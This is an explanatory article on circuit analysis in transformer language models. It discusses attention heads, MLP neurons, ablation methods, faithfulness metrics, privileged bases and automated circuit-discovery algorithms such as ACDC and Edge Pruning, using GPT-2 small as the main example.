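# Attention Heads, MLP Blocks or Neurons: The Unit of Analysis in Transformer Circuits

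## Background: transformer parts, circuits and how a circuit is tested

Circuit analysis is a branch of interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the small part of the network that produces it. This part is called a circuit, and its components depend on how finely the researcher divides the network beforehand. GPT-2 small, a much-studied language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, can be divided into 156 attention heads and MLP blocks. The MLP blocks contain 36,864 hidden units in total. Most circuits in language models have been described at the level of heads and blocks, and critics argue that this hides where the computation happens.

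### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

Between the input and the logits, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small holds 768 numbers. It starts as an embedding of the token plus an encoding of its position. Every layer then adds to it:

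stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) established this way of describing the architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and later circuit work adopted much of their notation. The description is useful because the final residual stream is a plain sum. Apart from a rescaling step (layer normalisation), each part's contribution to a given logit is one term of that sum, which an analyst can inspect or replace separately.

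Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that carry information from one token position to another. Each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends. The query matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query vector, and the key matrix turns the stream at that position and each earlier one into a key vector. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that key's position, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The value and output matrices determine what information the head moves. The value matrix computes a value vector at each position, the head averages these vectors using the weights, and the output matrix maps the average (64 numbers in GPT-2 small) back to the width of the stream.

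An MLP block processes each position separately, in three steps. First, a matrix called the up-projection expands the stream into a longer list of numbers (from 768 to 3,072 in GPT-2 small). Then a nonlinearity acts on each number separately. GPT-2 uses GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to about zero. Finally, a second matrix, the down-projection, returns the list to its original length. A neuron is one of the 3,072 hidden units, and its activation is its value after the nonlinearity. The down-projection gives each neuron a fixed vector, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus a constant. A neuron's activation can therefore change only the size and sign of its vector's contribution to the output.

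GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Its components are 144 whole heads and 12 whole MLP blocks.

### Circuits, nodes and edges

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are terms in the model's computation and whose edges are the interactions between those terms. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. This definition doesn't fix the size of a node, so a node can be a single neuron or a whole block. The choice of size is called granularity. In practice, nodes are typically attention heads or entire submodules, such as the MLP block of layer 5, according to *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Some papers also separate nodes by token position, so one head at two positions counts as two nodes.

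An edge is easy to define because the residual stream is a sum. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) writes the input of each node as the sum of what all earlier nodes have added, and the edge from node *j* to node *i* is the term that *j* contributes. Removing this edge alters only the input of *i*, while removing *j* would alter the input of every node that reads from it.

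### Four test tasks

Circuit papers repeatedly study the same few small tasks, each with a template that generates many prompts. Every prompt is paired with a counterfactual prompt, a minimally changed version that either has a different answer or no longer determines the original answer.

| Task | Prompt | Right continuation | Change in the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | other names |
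| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any of 33 to 99 | "1732" becomes "1701" |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" | "he", not "she" | a name that goes with the other pronoun |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The parents" | "are", not "is" | "The parent" |

For three of the tasks, the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. On IOI, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

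The greater-than task has many right answers, so Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, add up the probability of all later years and subtract the probability of the start year and all earlier years. GPT-2 small scores 81.7% on this measure, which ranges from −100% to 100%. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, count only years more than ten away from the start year on either side, so their greater-than scores are not directly comparable with earlier scores.

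The agreement task also has harder versions, in which another noun stands between the subject and its verb or the verb sits inside a relative clause. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the task on Llama 3.1 8B, which is far larger than GPT-2 small.

### Taking a node out

Researchers test whether a node matters by removing it and running the model again. They have to replace its output in the sum with something, and there are three main substitutes in the literature.

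Zero ablation sets the node's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it and suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value, and later nodes may rely on an earlier node's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some dataset, which preserves whatever is constant across that dataset and removes whatever varies, so the choice of dataset matters. For IOI, Wang and colleagues average over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would still contain the information that one name occurs twice.

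Counterfactual patching inserts the value that the node takes on the twin prompt. Papers also call it activation patching, interchange intervention or resampling ablation, although "activation patching" can also cover zero and mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues report the argument that this method is better because the node only takes values that occur in the model. Haider and colleagues object that zeros and means push the network into unfamiliar states, and that a search for a circuit there may assemble a new solution from the surviving parts without finding the one that the model normally uses.

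In patching, the choice of twin prompt partly defines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the twin prompt replaces a name with a random one, the test becomes whether the model chooses the right name over a random name. Patched values can also push the model toward wrong answers. An MLP block that normally makes the years after 32 more likely will, with its activation from the "1701" prompt, do the same for the years after 01, many of which are wrong. When Hanna and colleagues patched their greater-than circuit in this way and left the rest of the model alone, the score fell from 81.7% to −36.6%, meaning that the model gave wrong years more probability than right ones.

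Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, replaces a node's output only along chosen paths, such as the direct path from one head to the logits, and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. It can therefore separate a node's direct effect from its effect through later nodes.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A proposed circuit has to pass two tests. It should produce the behaviour when everything outside it is gone, and the behaviour should vanish when the circuit itself is gone. Let *m* be the task score averaged over a dataset, for instance the logit difference, with M for the full model, C for the model with only the circuit intact, C̄ for the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ for the model with every node ablated. Arora and colleagues then define

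faithfulness = [*m*(C) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(M) − *m*(∅)]

completeness = [*m*(C̄) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(M) − *m*(∅)]

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and, despite the name, completeness 0.

In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the fully ablated model has 0.5. With only the circuit intact, the difference is 3.3, so faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. With only the circuit ablated, it is 1.2, so completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.2. The circuit alone restores four fifths of the behaviour, but one fifth remains without it, so nodes outside the circuit can produce part of it.

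Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because many models contain nodes that make the right answer less likely, and a circuit without them may score higher than the full model. Whether that is a success depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues argue that the word covers two separate aims, finding the nodes that help performance and reproducing the model's behaviour, including the parts that hurt performance. They measure the two separately and describe circuit metrics as largely unstandardised. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, use "faithfulness" for the divergence between the full output distributions of circuit and model, where lower is better. A faithfulness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the kind of ablation used.

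### The hand-found IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues' account of IOI in GPT-2 small is the standard example of a circuit made of components. They worked backwards from the logits, using path patching to find the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

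| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | produce the same signal with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | bring the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
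| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over if the name movers are missing |

The algorithm finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. As evidence for the name movers' role, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name through a name mover's value and output matrices. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name occurs twice and a stronger one for where that name first appears. Patching in S-inhibition outputs with both signals reversed moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as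 it had favoured "Mary".

With all heads outside the circuit mean-ablated, the circuit's logit difference comes within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87% (Wang and colleagues do not subtract the empty-circuit baseline). This score is less decisive than it looks, because a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came even closer, within 0.1, although the backup heads clearly matter. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads compensated.

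They therefore set a stricter test of completeness than the ratio above. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave similar scores. That later ratio covers only the case where K is the whole circuit. The circuit passed for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. However, a greedy search for subsets that fail the test found differences between the two scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit omits something that the model can use.

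The MLP blocks are the larger gap. Wang and colleagues left all twelve running throughout their main experiments, so the 87% is the result for 26 heads plus every MLP block in the model. Their path patching also lets a head's influence pass through any MLP blocks on the way to the next head, so an arrow between two heads in the diagram may include unexamined computation from several blocks. In an appendix, they report that ablating the first MLP block alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the other eleven does little, but ablating all eleven together brings the difference to −1.1, and the model can no longer do the task. The later blocks are therefore necessary as a group. They may duplicate one another, or each may supply a small share, but the experiment cannot distinguish these cases or show which of the 36,864 neurons are involved.

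### How the unit changed

The first circuits were made of single neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the connections between them in vision models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, dates this research programme's move to language models to 2021, when attention heads became its main object of study. Language researchers outside the programme had by then been linking single neurons to sentiment and syntax for several years. Wang and colleagues' circuit followed in 2022, based on a definition that they call coarser than the one in *Zoom In*. Neurons had meanwhile fallen out of favour because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and from 2023 many researchers turned to the features of sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation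 vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned set. These features become the nodes of a circuit, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct remains as an error term. Since 2025 some researchers, including Haider and colleagues and Arora and colleagues, have returned to neurons.

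## What counts as a node, and what counts as a neuron

Whether to select nodes or edges and how large to make the nodes are separate choices, and together they determine the graph in which a researcher searches for a circuit. Researchers often conflate these choices because some papers use "node" as the opposite of "edge" and others use it as the opposite of "neuron". The word "neuron" also refers to at least four different objects inside a transformer, and for some of them the architecture gives no reason to study one at a time.

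### Nodes against edges, large units against small

A researcher can choose which units to keep in a circuit (node selection) or which connections to keep (edge selection). ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a 2023 algorithm, selects edges. It starts from the full graph and deletes every edge whose removal barely changes the task score. Either method can be used with large or small units.

| | Selecting nodes | Selecting edges |
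|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | node attribution patching, a baseline in MIB | ACDC; the edge pruning of Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Neurons | Haider and colleagues; most experiments of Arora and colleagues | one experiment of Arora and colleagues |

Which of two circuits is smaller can depend on whether one counts edges or nodes. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Haider and colleagues report that edge pruning removes 94.8% of the edges, yet 82 of the 144 heads and all twelve MLP blocks keep at least one connection. Their own method, which prunes nodes, leaves only 34 heads and six MLP blocks. If all of these remain connected, as they assume in order to count edges, the method removes 93.7% of the edges, slightly less than edge pruning does. They need this assumption because node masks identify which units a task requires but not which of those units exchange information, a limitation they acknowledge.

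The choice between nodes and edges also affects benchmark scores when the size of the units stays fixed. Arora and colleagues compare methods on MIB's five tasks for Llama 3.1, with every method dividing the model into heads and MLP blocks. They score each method by the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. Random selection scores 0.74, while a simple gradient-based method scores 0.08 when it ranks edges and 0.45 when it ranks nodes. Some of this gap probably arises because MIB measures a circuit's size in edges, and selecting a node adds all its edges.

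The choice of unit and the choice of whether to trace edges are easy to confuse because smaller units require much more computation to trace edges. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. GPT-2 small has about 11,300 pairs of components in which one can feed the other, ignoring token positions and the separate query, key and value inputs. It has about 623 million pairs of MLP neurons in different layers. Arora and colleagues restrict their search to the thousand or so highest-scoring neurons before tracing edges between them, which still leaves up to half a million candidate edges per example. Most edge methods still use large units, so papers that switch to neurons often don't trace edges.

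*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that collects thirteen discovery algorithms under a common interface. Users can choose the "node" level, which gives each whole head or MLP block one importance score, or the "neuron" level, which gives each channel of a head and each MLP neuron its own. Haider and colleagues also describe their method as "node-level", but they mean that it prunes nodes rather than edges, and their nodes range from whole blocks down to single neurons. A circuit of individual neurons is therefore node-level in their terms but neuron-level in CircuitKIT's.

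The two usages lead to descriptions of ACDC that seem to conflict. Seth and colleagues call it "node-only by construction" because the edges it prunes run between whole heads and blocks. Haider and colleagues classify the same algorithm as edge pruning and present node pruning as the alternative. Both descriptions are correct, since Seth and colleagues are referring to the size of the units and Haider and colleagues to what the algorithm removes.

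### Four objects with one name

Seth and colleagues note that most work in the field uses "MLP neuron" for a hidden unit of an MLP block. CircuitKIT's default setting instead scores the coordinates of the vector that the block reads from and writes to the residual stream. They chose this default because it uses fewer computing resources and treats MLP blocks and attention heads alike. In GPT-2 small, a user who asks for neurons without changing the setting gets 768 scores per MLP block, none of them for the block's 3,072 hidden units. An option named `post_act` switches to the hidden units. Pruning is one of the library's main uses, and Seth and colleagues value neuron-level scores because they map directly onto the units that the pruning tools remove. In MLP blocks those are the hidden units, so the direct mapping seems to require `post_act`.

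Haider and colleagues count both hidden units and output coordinates as neurons, describing them as "neurons in the first and second linear layers" of the MLP, abbreviated M1 and M2. Their appendix gives M1 3,072 entries per layer, which identifies it as the hidden layer, and M2 768, which identifies it as the block's output. They report in their abstract that their method prunes 59.8% more neurons than earlier methods "in the least favorable setting". This figure matches the M2 results on IOI, where their method prunes 59.9% and the best earlier one 0.1%, so it describes output coordinates. For hidden units on the same task, the gap is 73.6 percentage points.

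"Neuron" can also mean an attention channel, which is one coordinate of a head's averaged value vector before the output matrix. Haider and colleagues mask 768 of these "attention neurons" per layer in GPT-2 small, 64 for each of the twelve heads, and CircuitKIT scores the same kind of unit.

Several papers also call the coordinates of the residual stream neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as one component of the hidden state vector that a layer produces. Four of its five authors also wrote the node-pruning paper, which uses the word for the other three objects but not this one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) refers to the "neuron basis" of the residual stream and adds that there is little reason to expect features to line up with it.

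Arora and colleagues use "neuron basis" most broadly, applying it to MLP activations (the hidden units), MLP outputs, the residual stream and attention outputs in their comparison. They take attention outputs after the output matrix, so these coordinates are a fifth object, distinct from attention channels. In their title, "neuron basis" refers only to the hidden units.

| What "neuron" refers to | Number per layer in GPT-2 small | Who uses it this way |
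|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit of an MLP block | 3,072 | Arora and colleagues; Haider and colleagues (M1); CircuitKIT as an option |
| Coordinate of an MLP block's output | 768 | Haider and colleagues (M2); CircuitKIT by default |
| Attention channel | 768 | Haider and colleagues; CircuitKIT |
| Coordinate of the residual stream | 768 | *Neurons Speak in Ranges*; Cunningham and colleagues |

These usages have affected results as well as wording. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features treated MLP outputs as neurons. In their own tests, circuits of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, and they suggest that a property called a privileged basis explains the difference.

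### Arbitrary axes in an attention head

A list of activations describes a vector relative to a set of coordinate axes, or basis, so studying one entry means studying the vector along one axis. This makes sense if something about the model distinguishes that axis from all other directions. Arora and colleagues call a basis privileged when the architecture encourages features to align with its axes, by applying operations that treat some directions differently from others. One can test for this by changing the axes, adjusting the weights to compensate, and checking whether the model still computes the same function. If it does for every invertible change of axes, the original axes were arbitrary.

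An attention head fails to single out any axes for its channels. Let *x*ₛ be the residual stream at position *s* and *a*ₛ the attention weight on that position. The head computes

*z* = Σₛ *a*ₛ W_V *x*ₛ

head output = W_O *z*

where W_V is the value matrix, W_O the output matrix and the entries of *z* are the channels. Now take any invertible matrix M of the right size (64 by 64 in GPT-2 small), replace W_V with M W_V and replace W_O with W_O M⁻¹. The attention weights come from the query and key matrices, so they stay the same. The channels become M*z*, and the head's output is

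W_O M⁻¹ M *z* = W_O *z*

exactly as before. (Where the value vectors include a constant bias, M multiplies that too.) The model gives the same answer to every possible prompt, yet every channel may now hold a different number.

An invented head with two channels makes the consequence concrete. Suppose that on some prompt the channels are *z* = (2, −4), and that the output matrix adds 1 times the first channel and 0 times the second to the logit difference. The contribution is 2. Let

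M = [1 1; 1 −1], with inverse M⁻¹ = [½ ½; ½ −½]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The new channels are (2 − 4, 2 + 4) = (−2, 6), the new output weights are (½, ½), and the contribution is −1 + 3 = 2 again. Ablating one channel at a time, by setting it to zero, gives different results in the two versions:

| | Channels | Output weights | Contribution | Channel 1 ablated | Channel 2 ablated |
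|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (2, −4) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weights changed by M | (−2, 6) | (½, ½) | 2 | 3 | −1 |

An analyst studying the original weights would report that only channel 1 contributes to the answer. With the changed weights, the analyst would report that both channels contribute and that channel 1 works against the right answer. Yet the two models give the same output for every prompt. The number of channels in a circuit therefore depends on how the head's weights are stored.

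The whole head does not have this problem. If the analyst ablates both channels, the contribution falls to zero in either version, because M acts only inside the head. This is a good reason to treat a head as one unit. But an analyst can also divide a head in ways that do not depend on M. For example, the product W_O W_V is the same in both versions, so the analyst can use its singular directions in place of the channels.

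### Why the hidden units of an MLP block are different

An MLP block has the same sequence of two matrices, but with a nonlinearity between them. Write *u* for the hidden layer before the nonlinearity σ, so that the output is W_down σ(*u*), leaving out the constant. If M multiplies the up-projection and its bias, and M⁻¹ the down-projection as before, the output becomes

W_down M⁻¹ σ(M*u*)

and M⁻¹ can no longer cancel M, because σ stands between them.

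With the numbers from the attention example, the change of axes alters the function the block computes. Let *u* = (2, −4), keep the output weights (1, 0) and let σ be ReLU, a nonlinearity that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU turns (2, −4) into (2, 0), and the block contributes 2. After the change of axes, the hidden layer is (−2, 6), ReLU turns it into (0, 6), and the output weights (½, ½) give 3.

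Some changes do pass through the nonlinearity. Reordering the hidden units always works, because σ treats every entry alike, so the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. With ReLU, an analyst can also double everything that enters a neuron and halve its column in the down-projection, since ReLU of 2*u* is twice ReLU of *u* for any *u*. Godfrey and colleagues worked out the general case in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022). They look for every invertible matrix A that has a matching invertible matrix B with

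σ(A*u*) = B σ(*u*) for all *u*

so that the next layer can undo B. For ReLU, the only such matrices combine a reordering with a positive rescaling of each unit. They also prove that one can recover the axes of the hidden layer, up to scaling, from this set of allowed changes alone. The nonlinearity therefore determines the axes, whatever the trained weights happen to be.

GPT-2 uses GELU. *Relative Representations* (2024) gives the same general form for this nonlinearity, a reordering combined with a separate scaling of each unit, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds that the only scaling GELU permits is by 1. GELU maps 1 to about 0.84 and 2 to about 1.95, which is more than twice as much, so halving the output would not undo a doubling of the input. GPT-2's neurons can therefore be reordered but not rescaled.

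Llama models have a gated MLP, in which each neuron's activation is the product of a number that has passed through a nonlinearity (SiLU, which resembles GELU) and a number that comes straight from the up-projection. Like the nonlinearity, this entry-by-entry multiplication prevents an analyst from mixing neurons without changing the model's function. However, the number from the up-projection enters linearly, so an analyst can flip the signs of a neuron's row in the up-projection and its column in the down-projection and leave the function unchanged. The neuron's activation then changes sign on every input. Arora and colleagues describe the positive and negative activations of each Llama neuron separately, but which activations count as positive depends on the sign convention of the stored weights.

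A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron does, because the answer doesn't depend on how someone chose to write down the weights. The answer may not be simple, because although the nonlinearity encourages features to align with neurons during training, a model can still spread one feature over many neurons or represent several features with one.

### Privileged axes in the residual stream

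Like attention channels, the coordinates of the residual stream can be replaced with completely different ones without changing the model's function. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, observe that the parts of a transformer read from the stream and write to it through matrices. One can therefore transform the whole stream and adjust all these matrices to match. The model adds the output vector of each MLP block to the stream, so the coordinates of that vector can be replaced in the same way. The hidden units are unaffected, because the adjusted up-projection undoes the transformation before the nonlinearity acts.

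Layer normalisation is a small exception to this argument. It subtracts the mean over all coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and both steps depend on the choice of axes.

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues later found the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached an absolute value above 6 somewhere in the test data. If the stream's axes were arbitrary, a feature should instead spread over all of them, with each coordinate holding roughly 1/√*d* of its magnitude in a stream of width *d*, which is less than 3% for a width of 1,280.

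They also used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, because it needs no arbitrary threshold. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If features lie in random directions, the coordinates of the residual stream for a given token should also have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured values were far higher. After a random rotation of the same activations, they fell almost exactly to 3, so the heavy tails depended on the particular axes in which the model stores its activations. A value above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out.

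To find the cause of the heavy tails, Elhage and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike. The tails remained and were, if anything, slightly heavier. They then rotated the residual stream of this trained model and adjusted its matrices to match. The loss barely changed, which confirms that the trained model does not need its original axes, even with rounding errors in the computation.

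Their most informative experiment introduced rotations during training. In one model, every layer computed in the same axes, but a fixed random rotation separated those axes from the ones in which the stream carried information between layers. This model trained as well as the original. Its stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the axes where the layers computed. In another model, each read from the stream and each write to it had its own random rotation, and the heavy tails nearly vanished. The alignment therefore seems to develop when many layers train in the same axes.

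This points to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training. Adam, the usual choice, scales the update to each weight by a running record of that weight's gradients, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues thought Adam was the most likely cause but said they had not proved it. In a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, Caples and Neuhaus reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters. When they trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead, which applies no such scaling, the privileged basis disappeared. This is direct evidence that Adam is the cause, although the model was tiny.

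Axes can be "privileged" in two ways. The architecture may impose them, as it does for MLP hidden units, or training may favour certain axes even though the architecture does not, as in the residual stream. A residual-stream coordinate can therefore stand out in a trained model and deserve study, but the outlier experiments do not show that ordinary coordinates each carry a recognisable concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds many unrelated concepts in single residual-stream coordinates, which is what we would expect if the axes were arbitrary, and its result may not hold for hidden units.

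Attention channels may be similar. Adam also updates the value and output matrices weight by weight, so training could give some channels a special role that the architecture does not require. Elhage and colleagues measured only the residual stream. A similar test for channels would apply a random rotation inside each head, as M does in the example, and check whether circuits made of the trained channels are smaller than circuits made of the rotated ones.

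## The argument that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse

Most automated searches for circuits treat each attention head and each MLP block as a single unit. Haider and colleagues object that a few neurons inside a block may produce a behaviour, and a search that can only keep or drop the whole block will not find them. How serious this problem is depends on how the searches score a block and what a researcher wants the circuit to explain.

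### Three search methods

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of earlier circuit researchers into three steps. Those researchers chose a behaviour with a dataset and a score, chose how finely to divide the model, and then patched activations until only the necessary parts remained. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step. It starts with the complete graph and visits the nodes from the output back towards the input. At each node, it replaces the value on each incoming edge, one at a time, with the value from the twin prompt and computes the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The search is greedy because it never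 reconsiders a deletion.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC takes a lot of compute because it runs the model over the dataset separately for every edge. Haider and colleagues give the number of runs as the square of the number of edges, but the published algorithm tests each edge only once.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate. For each edge, it takes the difference between what the edge carries on the two prompts and multiplies it by the gradient of the task score, which measures how steeply the score responds to a small change at that point. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole graph. EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute value of this attribution score and keeps the top *k*. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed the algorithm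 in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. It can't use KL divergence as the task score because the divergence is at its minimum while the graph is complete, so the gradient is zero and every edge would get an attribution score of zero. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a later version finds more faithful circuits by using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

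Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, learns which edges to keep. Each edge from node *j* to node *i* receives a mask *z*ⱼᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, and node *i* reads

input of *i* = Σⱼ [ *z*ⱼᵢ *y*ⱼ + (1 − *z*ⱼᵢ) *ỹ*ⱼ ]

where *y*ⱼ is the output of node *j* on the original prompt and *ỹ*ⱼ its output on the twin. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together. One term of the objective keeps the circuit's output close to the model's, another pushes masks towards zero, and at the end the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Every node now reads its own mixture, so the program has to store the output of each earlier node separately, which takes a lot of memory.

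Bhaskar and colleagues ran all three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, removing 96.6% of the edges each time. A lower KL divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

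Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits do worse than chance at this size. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced Edge Pruning, and ACDC does much better on the single-template version of IOI used in the paper that introduced ACDC. A workshop paper, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combines the two gradient methods, using attribution scores to narrow the graph before edge pruning starts. The combined method runs 46% faster than the baselines and, on IOI, keeps S-inhibition heads that attribution patching alone discards at high sparsity.

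### Why the searches stop at components

None of these methods requires large units. Conmy and colleagues let the analyst choose the size of a node. They ran ACDC on individual neurons and residual-stream coordinates in two toy transformers compiled from short programs, and it recovered exactly the units that the programs use. Large units nevertheless remain the convention for real language models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives attention heads and MLP layers as ACDC's nodes.

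Researchers usually stop at heads and MLP blocks because smaller units create too many edges. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges for GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks, treating each head's query, key and value inputs separately and adding nodes for the model's input and output. If each of the 36,864 MLP neurons becomes a node, there are about 623 million edges between neurons alone (66 pairs of layers with 3,072 × 3,072 neuron pairs in each). Testing them all at the rate of the five-hour ACDC run in the table would take about eleven years. Edge Pruning would need a mask for each edge, which is more than five times the number of parameters in the model.

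Attribution scores take less computation, but the number of pairs is still a problem. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a study of fast approximations to patching, shows that the score of an edge is the dot product of two vectors, one depending only on the sending node and the other only on the receiving node. The model's ordinary passes provide both vectors, but each pair still needs its own dot product. In GPT-2 small, this takes about 478 billion multiplications per token position, roughly four thousand times as many as a forward pass. An analyst can avoid most of them by multiplying the weight matrices together in advance, but the resulting table of neuron-to-neuron weights is eleven times the size of all the MLP weights. *AtP* suggests looking for ways to compute only the largest estimates.

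These figures explain why researchers rarely trace edges between neurons, but not why so few circuits use neurons as nodes. Patching each of GPT-2 small's neurons once takes 36,864 runs, only about 12% more than the 32,923 that ACDC needs for its edges. In larger models, the number of runs becomes prohibitive. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens when each position counts separately. However, attribution patching scores all of them with the same two forward passes and one backward pass, and the analyst can then check the highest-ranked neurons by real patching. In their tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, this method found the most important neurons with less compute than any alternative they tried.

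Kramár and colleagues expect attribution scores to work better for neurons and heads than for whole layers, because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change better than that of a large one. For whole layers, they recommend that researchers consider ordinary patching. The compute required is therefore a good reason to avoid analysing edges between neurons, but not to avoid analysing neurons as nodes.

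### The premises of the argument

The case against coarse units, as Haider and colleagues make it, rests on four premises:

1. Component-level methods keep or drop each component whole.
2. Much of what they keep does not matter for the task.
3. One component can do several jobs.
4. An explanation should leave out what does not matter.

These methods treat each component as a whole by construction, although they allow some finer distinctions. An edge-based circuit can keep a block's connection to one later head and cut its connection to another, and some graphs also separate token positions. But each remaining edge carries the block's entire output vector. In practice, these methods hardly select among MLP blocks. Haider and colleagues find that on the IOI, gendered-pronoun and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small, neither EAP nor Edge Pruning disconnects any of the twelve MLP blocks, while Edge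 Pruning disconnects 43% to 75% of the heads. A block has 3,072 neurons and probably contains something useful for almost any task, so it nearly always stays in the circuit.

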